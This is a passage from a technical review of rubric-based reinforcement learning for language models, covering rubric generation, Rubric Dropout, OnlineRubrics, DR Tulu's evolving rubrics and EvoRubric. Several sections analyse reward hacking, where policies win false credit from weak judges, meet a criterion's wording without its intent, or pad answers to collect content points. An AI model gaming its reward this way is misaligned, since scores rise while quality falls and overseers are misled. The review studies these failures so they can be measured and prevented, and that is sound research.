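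With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the generator, the method averaged 79.2% on the nine sets, compared with 71.1% for plain prompting and 76.0% for Chasing the Tail. Using only the first comparison gave 76.1%, and using only the second gave 77.3%. The 79.2% can't be compared directly with RubricArmor's 77.1% because the generators differ, but each method beat Chasing the Tail by about three points in its own test.

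The theoretical case for the method assumes that training produces a policy that meets every criterion and otherwise changes as little as possible. Real policies usually meet only some of the criteria. The measured benefits are smaller in training than in judging. On BiGGen Bench, policies trained with rubrics from either method scored within one point of those trained with Chasing the Tail. On AlpacaEval, corrected for length, their largest lead over Chasing the Tail was 2.8 points.

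Both methods also depend on a model to recognise when one response is worse than another. If the model misses an error in a tax calculation, RubricArmor will not confirm the defect, and the other method may reject the criterion that would have caught it.

### Flat lists and trees

RRD splits broad criteria into narrower ones but presents the result as a flat list. Qian and colleagues tested whether a generator identifies more important criteria if it builds a tree, dividing overall quality into headings and the headings into criteria. GLM-4.7-Flash wrote rubrics both ways for prompts from HealthBench and RubricBench. Two judge models measured coverage, the share of expert criteria that a rubric matched. Because building a tree takes several calls, the researchers also ran the flat method the same number of times for each prompt and averaged the results.

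| Judge | One flat list | Repeated flat lists, averaged | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.2% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 42.1% | 41.1% | 43.9% |

Qian and colleagues' comparison is too weak to support their conclusion that the tree's advantage does not come from the additional calls. They averaged the coverage of several flat lists, which gives the coverage of a typical list. Pooling the lists' criteria would cover more, as Rubricon's pooled drafts suggest. The two flat conditions use the same method and should score about the same, but with DeepSeek as the judge they differ by 4.6 points, while the tree leads the averaged lists by only 0.6 points.

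There is better evidence that a tree helps the judge interpret individual criteria. The researchers edited correct responses to violate known criteria, then counted how often a judge identified exactly those violations. Showing the judge the headings above each criterion raised this share in all six settings, by 0.5 to 4.3 points. For example, "Includes repairs" is easier to apply if the judge can see that it belongs under "Cost of buying". The tree can also be used to save work, by checking the criteria under a heading only if the judge flags a possible problem there, but the judge then misses every violation under a heading it wrongly clears. Using the tree this way lowered accuracy in all six settings.

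A further experiment compared ways of choosing criteria within a rubric. Instructing the generator to write criteria that separate responses and get consistent verdicts had little effect. Selecting criteria by how they behaved on six sample responses worked better on both counts, but 17.8% of the selected revisions failed a check of whether they were valid for the task. Checking validity first and then selecting by behavior on the responses gave the highest accuracy, though this was only 49.9% on 750 difficult pairs, compared with 48.1% for unguided criteria.

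The group's method, ARTS-Hybrid, combines these findings. It expands the most important headings first and considers several ways to split each one. It removes invalid splits, then has two judges score six responses. It favours criteria that separate the responses, get the same verdict from both judges and don't duplicate one another's verdicts. The check for duplicate verdicts can detect two criteria that differ in meaning but always pass and fail together, which RRD's overlap filter would miss because it compares what the criteria mean.

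ARTS-Hybrid did better than judging without a rubric on all six sets of response pairs, by between 1.2 points on JudgeBench (about four pairs) and 10.1 points on RewardBench's Chat-Hard set. It made little difference as a training signal. Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench rose from 34.9 to 35.2 with reasoning off and from 38.1 to 38.9 with reasoning on.

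## How fixed rubrics fail when a model is trained on them

The methods described so far mostly produce a static rubric. Training then changes the responses that the rubric has to score, and a rubric that ranked the first answers to the van question well may do badly a few hundred steps later. Three different things can go wrong, and papers often run them together:

| Failure | What might happen with the van rubric |
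|---|---|
| Faded criteria | Every answer now subtracts the resale value, so that criterion no longer separates them |
| False credit | The judge passes an answer that mentions resale value but never subtracts it |
| Missing criteria | The answers meet every criterion but run to five pages and include invented tax rules |

Unlike faded criteria, the other two failures can be reward hacking, because the score rises while the quality it is meant to measure stays flat or falls. When a criterion fades, the policy may have learned exactly the behavior the rubric describes.

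### Criteria that stop separating responses

*RuACT* (2026) measured how often criteria gave no training signal when Qwen3-4B was trained on the medical rubrics from Rubrics as Rewards, with eight responses per prompt. In 35.7% of about 123,000 prompt-criterion pairs, all eight responses met the criterion, and in another 25.2% none did. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so a criterion that scores them all equally cancels out whatever its weight. Only about 39% of the pairs could therefore influence the policy.

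The share of criteria without a signal was near 60% from the start and stayed there throughout the 200 training steps, although the share of prompts with at least one criterion that every response met rose from 88.8% to 91.5%. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* reports that when all the responses to a prompt get the same total score, it is almost always because they all satisfy the rubric rather than because they all fail it.

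Criteria that no response meets often describe something the model can do but rarely does unprompted. Adding such a criterion to the prompt raised its pass rate from 1.1% to 91.3%, whereas sampling 64 more responses produced a success for only 21% of these criteria. *RuACT* therefore gives the criteria as hints to a copy of the model and trains the model to imitate the copy's word choices.

When every response met a criterion, an independent judge still found some variation in quality in 71% of cases. *RuACT* therefore splits such criteria into narrower ones during training, much as RRD does beforehand. The narrower criteria raised the reward's agreement with an independent judge's ranking from 57.7% to 60.8%. When the narrower criteria were shuffled, the rewards still separated many responses, but agreement fell to 53.6%, so only some of the restored spread in scores reflects quality.

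Splitting alone raised the average on four benchmarks from 56.5% to 57.3%, no more than reweighting the existing criteria did. Splitting and hints together raised it to 59.1%.

### Credit for criteria that a response does not meet

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the judge's mistakes from omissions in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts with rubrics from RubricHub, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the same responses against the same rubrics. Since only the judge differs, any difference between the training judge's score and the panel's comes from judging.

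Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check and calculated

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject) ÷ (weight of all new credits)

| Training judge | Agreement with panel, medical / science | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% / 75.8% | rises from 39% to 65% | rises from 63% to 75% |
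| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% / 92.1% | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

With the weak judge in science, most new credits were already false at the first check, before the policy had much time to adapt. Part of the later rise in the false share may be arithmetic, because a policy that has stopped improving earns few genuine new credits, so the judge's ordinary errors make up more of the total.

HealthBench scores give more independent evidence of harm. The score of the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed much the same rise in false credit.

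Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36.0%, the response met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the response only implied, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each cause were nearly the same.

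The panel can be wrong too. Measured against verdicts from medical and science experts, two of its members scored slightly higher than GPT-OSS-120B and one slightly lower, all within about a point on a 100-point scale. Some of the credits it rejected may therefore have been deserved. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by planting known biases in a judge, so that they know in advance what a policy could exploit and can identify when it starts to do so.

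*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested judges without a panel. It took 1,000 responses judged correct during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever the criterion required, leaving the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one example, the criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only notes that guidelines differ by region, but the judge passes it.

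Loose wording is partly responsible. The criterion "considers the patient's location" makes that mistake more likely than "asks for the patient's location" does. Fan and Yoon's method rewrites such criteria during training, adjusts their weights, and gives credit only if the judge also finds the required content and support for it. With Qwen3-4B, removing the evidence checks lowered the score on HealthBench-Hard by 1.2 points, and freezing both wording and weights lowered it by 3.2. Each figure comes from a single training run.

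A developer without a stronger judge can still get a warning. Mahmoud and colleagues have the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how likely it would be to write them without the rubric:

gap = (average log-probability per token without the rubric) − (the same with the rubric)

The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy comes to write such responses unprompted. It tracked the panel's score closely in all four runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's own score kept rising almost to the end, so it could not be used to detect the peak in the panel's score.

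### Qualities that the rubric leaves out

To find the rubric's gaps, the same researchers kept the panel and took away the rubric. They compared the original model with the medical policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. (The paper's own counts, which leave out ties, give about 86% and 82%.) These are the panel's average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7:

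| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The make-up of the rubrics likely explains this. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require claims to be correct or require the response to leave something out. During training, the pass rate on the criteria that reward content rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the pass rate on those that require correctness or omission fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

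Longer responses contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims. As responses to a prompt met more of the "contains something" criteria, the number of errors rose, but the share of claims that were wrong barely changed. Training seems to have made the policy's responses longer more than it made their individual claims less accurate.

The size of the reversal depends partly on the judging instructions. For judging without a rubric, the researchers told the panel to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is reasonable, but it penalizes exactly what the rubric encouraged. No human readers took part. On HealthBench prompts, the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24. HealthBench's rubrics put more weight on avoiding faults (22.5%), but this can't explain the smaller fall, because the policy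 was trained on the RubricHub rubrics in both cases.

False credit makes the damage from missing criteria worse. Overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science under the weak judge, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 under the strong judge.

Some failures are hard to attribute to either the judge or the rubric, because the answer depends on how literally one reads the criterion. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes policies that satisfy the wording of an ambiguous criterion but miss its intent, for example by stating "I have ensured safety". The survey presents this as a synthesis of earlier work, without measurements of its own.

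### Rubric Dropout

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed rubric is safer if the policy can't rely on any one criterion. At each training step, their method randomly leaves some of the criteria, usually 30% or 50%, out of the reward. At least three criteria always remain, and all responses to a prompt are scored on the same ones, so their scores stay comparable. The method needs no new criteria or extra calls to the judge.

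Suppose a policy opens every answer with a neat bulleted summary to satisfy "is well organised". With dropout, the habit pays only on the steps that include this criterion. More generally, let *f* be the chance that a criterion drops out, and let *d* be the number of points by which a response beats its group's average on one criterion. Before GRPO rescales the scores, the response's total lead has

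average = (1 − *f*) × (sum of *d*)

variance = *f*(1 − *f*) × (sum of *d*²)

Suppose two van answers each lead their group by 2 points, one through a single criterion and the other through half a point on each of four. If *f* is 0.5, both lead by 1 point on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 1 point for the first and 0.5 for the second. Noisy rewards slow learning, so the policy should learn one-criterion tricks more slowly than broad improvements. It should also be slower to learn a real improvement that only one criterion captures, such as subtracting the resale value. Yang and colleagues call this argument an intuition, not an established mechanism.

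They trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub's medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored the model being trained on other benchmarks. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's HealthBench-Hard score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%, while its score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The next table gives the stronger judge's scores for this model. False credit is the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini passed and the stronger judge rejected, and "late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

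| Criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard: peak | Late | Late false credit | ResearchQA: peak | Late | Late false credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. On ResearchQA, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given 67.5%, well above the later score with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when it's unclear when to stop training.

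The medical gains are also uncertain. Nearly every result comes from one training run, but the group trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with 50% dropout. The first run scored 26.2%, 3 points above training without dropout, and the second scored 23.1%, slightly below training without dropout. The science gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest model are harder to attribute to chance.

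Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If two van criteria both reward mentioning the mileage limit, dropping each with 50% probability removes both only a quarter of the time. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across all six combinations of subject and model size. The 2.8-point difference compares only the later of two medical runs for each method, and averaging both runs reduces it to about 0.9.

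Reweighting the rubric did worse here than leaving it unchanged, scoring 27.0% on HealthBench-Hard late in training, but it helped slightly in *RuACT*. Training length may explain the difference, because *RuACT* stopped at 200 steps and the decline in Yang and colleagues' medical runs began later than that.

Dropout mainly addresses false credit. It can't make a criterion useful again when every response meets it, or add a missing one. The stronger judge also scores against a rubric, so the experiment can't detect harm to a quality that neither the training nor the test rubrics mention. *RubricArmor* (2026) objects that dropout leaves a rubric's defects in place, but it presents its own method, which repairs rubrics before training, as a complement to dropout.

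### Which failures new criteria can cure

Adding new criteria is a natural fix when every response meets the existing ones, provided the new criteria reward real differences in quality. It helps less when no response meets a criterion, because the policy has to produce the behaviour at least once before it can be rewarded.

The main remedy for false credit is a better judge. A longer rubric gives a weak judge more chances to err, and it may misjudge harder criteria most. Rewriting criteria can also help, because splitting a criterion with several parts prevents the most common type of error that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

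When a rubric omits something important, even a judge that applies it perfectly can reward the wrong answer. The reward has to include the missing quality, either as a new criterion or through an overall grade. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding targeted penalties but did not test them. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, penalties guessed in advance made no difference, so penalties probably need to be based on faults that the policy actually shows. Some penalties also require a capable judge. A length limit is easy to check, but checking that an answer "contains no false claims about tax" requires knowledge of tax law.

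A rubric's usefulness may also depend on when in training it is applied. Fan and Yoon trained a fresh Qwen3-4B on the final rubric their method had produced. It scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 13.0 when the rubric changed during training and 8.8 for the untrained model. If this result holds beyond a single run, criteria written for mistakes a policy makes late in training are of little use earlier on.

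## Adding criteria from the model's latest responses

A rubric generator has to see a policy's current responses to write criteria that fit the policy's current mistakes. OnlineRubrics and the training method behind the research agent DR Tulu supply these responses during training. Neither method trains the generator. It gets the same instructions at every step, and a fixed rule determines what happens to the criteria it writes. If the policy starts adding invented tax rules to its answers about the van, the generator can read one of those answers and write a criterion against inventing tax rules before the next update.

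### OnlineRubrics

The method in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* starts with a rubric for each prompt, which in the main experiments comes from human writers. At every training step, it goes through this cycle:

1. The current policy and a second model, the control policy, write responses to the prompt, which form eight pairs.
2. For each pair, o3-mini reads the prompt, the existing rubric and both responses. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into criteria with positive weights.
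3. Another model call merges duplicates and combines their weights, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. GPT-4.1-mini judges the policy's responses on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

The control policy is either the model before training or the policy from the previous step. As the algorithm is written, the new criteria apply to only one update, and the next update that uses the same prompt starts again from the original rubric.

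The method uses no human preference labels, although some surveys suggest that human preferences drive these updates. o3-mini alone decides which differences deserve credit, with no check on its choices. Under its instructions, it must base every new criterion on one of the two responses and look for reward hacking. Because all the new weights are positive, the method can discourage a fault only by rewarding responses that avoid it.

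In one published example, a user wants an economical way to make a certain hydrocarbon from glyoxal. The human-written rubric has 20 criteria, and comparisons with the initial model added 13. One addition requires the answer to stay in one language, which a chemist writing a rubric would hardly think to include. Others are less convincing. One requires the answer to give only the necessary steps, while others require purification, reaction monitoring and advice on scaling up, which the user never mentioned. The additions carry 43 of the 94 positive points, so o3-mini's choices determine almost half of the maximum score.

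### The cost of a missing criterion

The paper justifies adding criteria with a limit on the error in training. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum over a complete list of criteria, and the rubric contains only some of them. The gradient, the direction in which training moves the policy's parameters, then differs from the one that the true reward would give. The paper proves that

error in the gradient ≤ *G* × (sum of the missing weights, ignoring minus signs)

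where *G* is the root-mean-square length of the gradient of a response's log-probability.

To see why, let *Y* be the part of the true reward that the rubric leaves out. The error is the average of *Y* times the gradient of the log-probability. That gradient averages to zero, so subtracting the mean of *Y* changes nothing, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the result to *G* times the standard deviation of *Y*. Each verdict is 0 or 1, so this standard deviation can't exceed the sum of the missing weights. (It can't exceed half the sum either, so the published limit is looser than it needs to be.)

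If the van rubric lacks a criterion on tax and one on ending the lease early, each with weight 3, the limit is 6*G*. Adding the tax criterion lowers the limit to 3*G* but may not reduce the actual error. If every response already covers tax, omitting that criterion causes no error, even though its weight counts toward the limit.

The argument also assumes that every criterion in the rubric is correct. Suppose o3-mini adds the tax criterion but also adds "presents the costs in a table", with weight 3, even though tables have nothing to do with quality. Extending the proof to cover this mistake brings the limit back to 6*G*. By this measure, a wrong criterion does as much harm as a missing one of the same weight. The proposition therefore supports adding good criteria, but it gives no reason to think the added criteria will be good. It also leaves out errors by the judge.

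### Results for OnlineRubrics

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on two sets of prompts with human-written rubrics. One has 1,500 general requests with about 10 criteria each, and the other has 1,864 expert questions in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics with 18 criteria each.

Two baselines also add to the human-written rubrics. One adds RLCF's fixed requirements to every rubric. The other has o3-mini write criteria from single responses by the initial model instead of from pairs. The first four columns of results in the table are for training on general requests, and the last two are for expert questions. All columns show win rates except GPQA-Diamond, which shows accuracy.

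| Training signal | New general requests | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | New expert questions | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 39.0% | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Judge's grade from 1 to 10 | 51.3% | 42.2% | 26.9% | 51.0% | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Model-written rubrics | 52.8% | 39.5% | 28.2% | 51.5% | 46.4% | 36.6% |
| Human-written rubrics | 62.2% | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 36.2% |
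| Human-written, plus fixed requirements | 59.1% | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 36.6% |
| Human-written, plus criteria from single responses | 64.9% | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% | 57.1% | 33.6% |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with initial model | 67.6% | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% | 61.0% | 37.6% |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with previous step | 68.2% | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 38.1% |

Both versions of OnlineRubrics did better than human-written rubrics alone on every measure. The lead on AlpacaEval is about 8 points but falls to 2.4–3.5 points after correcting for length, so longer answers probably explain much of it. On GPQA-Diamond, the lead is three or four of the 198 questions.

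Pairs also worked better than single responses on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. On new expert questions, however, the pairwise version that used the previous step's policy did slightly worse than the single-response version. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of using pairs, because the single responses came from the initial model rather than the policy in training.

The choice of control policy made little consistent difference, even though the policy from the previous step is almost identical to the current one and their responses differ mostly by chance. Giving o3-mini two different answers to compare therefore seems to matter more than showing it how training has changed the policy.

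OnlineRubrics did less well in a test by a rival group. In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with HealthBench's rubrics and tested them on the benchmark's hardest cases. With Qwen3-8B, OnlineRubrics scored 20.2 and the physicians' rubrics alone scored 20.5. With Qwen3-4B, OnlineRubrics scored 5.9, the physicians' rubrics alone scored 15.8, and the untrained model scored 12.6. Each result comes from one run with four responses per prompt, whereas the original experiments used 16. The smaller model's low score may therefore be due to the setup, but the larger model did not benefit from the added criteria either.

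### DR Tulu's evolving rubrics

DR Tulu is an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained it with a method called Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics (RLER). For each question, RLER keeps one list of criteria that never changes and another, the buffer, that does:

1. Before training, a model searches the web for the question and writes persistent criteria from the results.
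2. At each step, the policy writes eight reports. GPT-4.1 reads all eight, along with the search results behind them and the existing criteria, and writes up to five new criteria. Positive ones reward strengths or newly found facts, while negative ones penalise faults, such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look accurate.
3. GPT-4.1-mini scores each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion, and GRPO updates the policy.
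4. RLER calculates the standard deviation of the eight scores for each criterion in the buffer. It drops criteria with a standard deviation of zero and keeps the five with the highest values.

The search results can contain facts that GPT-4.1 didn't learn in training. OnlineRubrics has no such source, so its new criteria can't go far beyond what the policy and o3-mini have already learned. RLER's criteria can also last beyond a single update. The final training run went through the questions about 14 times, so a criterion that stayed in the buffer could be reused on many later passes. That run took about 27,000 GPU-hours. The 9,700 in Zhu and colleagues' comparison probably refers to an earlier version of the agent.

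### What the variance filter keeps

Suppose four answers to the van question receive the scores below, and the buffer has room for two criteria:

| Criterion | Scores | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions both leasing and buying | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | Dropped |
| Presents the costs in a table | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.50 | Kept |
| Subtracts the expected resale value | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.43 | Kept |
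| Explains the cost of ending the lease early | 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.25 | Dropped |

Dropping the first criterion is harmless for now, since it would have no effect in GRPO anyway. The other results are more questionable. Variance doesn't measure direction, so the table criterion has a standard deviation of 0.50 whether the answers with tables are better or worse. The filter, unlike the strong–weak edge, doesn't use evidence of which responses are better, so RLER relies on GPT-4.1 to write the criterion in the right direction.

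The filter also favours criteria that split the reports evenly. If one report in eight contains a dangerous error, the criterion against that error has a standard deviation of 0.33, and the filter may keep a criterion about tables instead. A criterion so vague that the judge's yes/no verdicts are effectively coin flips would typically have a higher standard deviation, about 0.47. The filter also eventually drops a penalty that has worked, so GPT-4.1 has to notice the fault again if it comes back.

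Contradictory criteria can also survive the filter. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan et al., 2026) adapted DR Tulu's released code to questions about people's feelings and intentions. In one case, the policy had to decide whether a clip from a talk about light contained a joke (it did not). The generator copied two positive criteria word for word and made the copies penalties, although its instructions forbid this. Responses that met the criteria therefore gained points and lost them again. The scores on each copy varied as much as those on its original, so the filter dropped neither.

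Three responses met both positive criteria, and so argued for the right answer, but the copies reduced their advantage from 1.11 to zero. Only two responses had a positive advantage, and both had received half credit on persistent criteria that wrongly assumed a joke.

### How much the evolving criteria contribute

Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's scores on four benchmarks by 6.4 to 16.0 points over the same agent after imitation training, but that gain also reflects the persistent criteria and separate rewards for citations, searches and format. When Shao and colleagues removed only the evolving criteria, the average on three benchmarks fell by up to 2 points. The gap between the two versions widened over 2,500 training steps, which fits the idea that fixed criteria become less useful as the model changes. The evolving criteria therefore seem to help, but they account for a small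 part of the improvement.

A separate experiment tested different static rubrics for 500 steps, without evolving criteria:

| Rubric | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| One general rubric | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Written without a search | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
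| Written from search results | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

The averages rise almost entirely because of ScholarQA. Half of that benchmark's score measures citations, which had their own reward during this part of training. Search results helped most on HealthBench, where rubrics written with them scored 3.1 points higher than rubrics written without a search. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, however, rubrics based on ordinary search did worse than prompt-only ones, so the benefit may depend on the questions or on how the generator uses the results.

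Search made the criteria more specific. A model with web access classified 56% of the persistent criteria and 52% of the evolving ones as stating a particular fact that a report should contain, compared with 22% of those written without a search. It rated nearly all of these facts as correct.

The citation reward doesn't seem to explain the later gains. Shao and colleagues split one training run in two at step 650 and switched off the citation reward in one branch. By step 1,300, the branch without the citation reward averaged 61.2 and the other 60.6. Both branches used the same kinds of rubric, so the result supports rubric rewards in general rather than the evolving criteria in particular.

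RLER can also work without a stronger model. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu was built from, served as both generator and judge, the agent gained 4.4 points in 1,000 steps, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. A better generator still helps. *EvoRubric* (2026), which is unrelated to EvoRubrics, applied a similar approach to medical prompts. Over three runs, the policy averaged 42.3 on HealthBench with GPT-4.1 as the generator and 39.5 with an untrained Qwen3-8B.

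### A single-question case study

To show how evolving criteria can correct unexpected behaviour, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B repeatedly on a single request for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation (a technique in which a model looks up documents before it answers). The initial rubric's only criterion was that the response should mention the first paper to propose the technique.

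Some responses contained Python code instead of a survey paper. One program loaded a file of questionnaire answers and compared them, apparently because the model took "survey" to mean a questionnaire. The initial criterion did not discourage this. In the run with evolving criteria, GPT-4.1 read these responses and wrote penalties for irrelevant code. As training went on, fewer responses contained code in that run than in the run with the fixed rubric.

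This is a good example of a fault that a rubric writer might not foresee. It is weak evidence of the size of the benefit, because almost any addition would have improved a rubric with one criterion. A static rubric that required a written survey with sections and references might have prevented the problem.

### Does updating matter, or only having more criteria?

A rubric that grows during training has two possible advantages. It has more criteria, and those criteria arrive when the policy needs them. Ong and colleagues compared RLER with a version that kept only the initial criteria. Qwen3.5-9B served as policy, generator and judge, and each figure is an average over three runs:

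| Task | Initial criteria only | With evolving criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions | 55.6 | 56.3 |
| Sentiment | 65.0 | 65.2 |
| Humour | 64.7 | 64.5 |
| Preferences | 56.5 | 56.1 |

The evolving criteria made no clear difference. Most responses were only a label or a short answer with one to three sentences of evidence, and Ong and colleagues suggest that responses this short differ in fewer ways that new criteria could capture. The result is therefore more a reason for caution about using evolving criteria with short answers than a failed replication of DR Tulu.

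*RARE* (2026) isolates the effect of a single update more directly. It trains a policy to write video scripts, with one rubric for all prompts of the same type. For each of three types, the researchers made two copies of the policy just before the rubric first changed. They then trained one copy with the old rubric and the other with the new one, using the same data in the same order. In all three cases, the copy trained with the new rubric wrote better scripts by a fixed standard. The new rubric may have helped because it drew on the policy's most recent responses, or simply because it was a better rubric.

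The retraining test that Fan and Yoon ran with MetaRubric comes closer to separating the two. By the end of training, the method had changed 45.2% of the criteria for HealthBench, but in two comparisons, retraining with the finished rubric alone recovered only 5.0% and 20.7% of the full method's gains. Timing seems to have mattered a great deal in those runs. Neither OnlineRubrics nor DR Tulu has had the equivalent test, which would train a new policy from the start on all the criteria collected in an earlier run.

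## Rubric generators and critics that learn during training

Unlike OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu, several later methods train the model that writes the criteria along with the policy. With training, this model could get better at finding what distinguishes the policy's latest answers from one another, and it could be a small model that needs little compute.

A generator and policy trained together can both earn higher rewards without the answers improving. If the generator were rewarded whenever the policy scored well, it could write an easy criterion such as "mentions the van", which the policy would learn to meet. Rewarding the generator for criteria that distinguish between answers prevents this, but a criterion such as "presents the costs in a table" can distinguish between answers without measuring their quality.

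A reference that doesn't change as the two models train has to determine which differences matter. It can be human labels, a frozen judge, an outside check of the facts or the original rubric. Rubric-ARM, for example, used preference labels.

### EvoRubric: one model writes answers and criteria

In *EvoRubric*, a single model, Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, plays both parts. Each training step works as follows:

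1. The model writes eight responses to a prompt.
2. Under a different instruction, the same model reads the responses, a fixed base rubric and any criteria remembered from earlier visits to the prompt. It then writes four sets of new criteria.
3. A frozen copy of the untrained model rejects criteria that contain errors, make unsupported demands or repeat others.
4. GPT-OSS-120B, also frozen, scores the responses.
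5. GRPO updates the model on both tasks, comparing responses with responses and sets of criteria with other sets.

The reward for a response is its score on the base rubric plus its score on the newer criteria, minus a penalty for excessive length. The reward for a set of criteria is higher if the criteria pass the check, if they separate the responses, and if the scores they produce correlate with the average scores from the other sets. The criteria from the set with the highest correlation are added to the prompt's memory, which holds up to ten. A criterion is removed from the memory once every response satisfies it.

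Agreement between sets is a weak check on their correctness because the same model wrote them all. Suppose three sets reward answers about the van for including tables, and one rewards subtracting the resale value. Four answers score 1, 1, 0, 0 under each table set and 1, 0, 1, 0 under the resale set. Each table set then has a correlation of 0.89 with the average of the others, and the resale set has a correlation of 0. A table criterion would enter the memory unless the frozen copy rejected it. The paper acknowledges that agreement does not establish correctness.

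The researchers trained each version three times and tested it on five benchmarks in medicine, writing and science, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge:

| Training signal | Average, Qwen3-8B | Average, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 54.5 |
| Static rubric | 52.9 | 59.1 |
| New criteria from an untrained generator | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| EvoRubric | 56.3 | 61.1 |

New criteria from an untrained generator of the same size added almost nothing to a static rubric. EvoRubric's static control used the same model, data and policy settings, but it used less compute because it didn't have to write, check and score new criteria. A fairer comparison is with a version that does all this work but doesn't train the model to write criteria. With Qwen3-8B, that version scored 41.6 on HealthBench, compared with 38.9 for the static rubric and 45.1 for full EvoRubric. Training the model to write criteria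 therefore seems to help. But because the model uses the same parameters to write criteria and answers, practice at finding faults in answers may also have improved the answers directly.

With the frozen copy's check in place, three annotators judged 5% of the final criteria for 20 medical prompts to be invalid. Without it, 39% were invalid, and the policy's score on LLMEval-Med fell to 47.8, below the untrained model's 49.3.

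The check didn't stop the criteria from becoming more alike. Between the first and fourth passes through the training data, the share of remembered criteria that were both valid and distinct fell from 89% to 75%. People compared EvoRubric's answers to 50 prompts with those of a policy trained with GPT-4.1's criteria. They preferred EvoRubric's answer in 24 cases and the other policy's in 19, a difference that could be due to chance.

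### RACE: training the generator when the rubric fails

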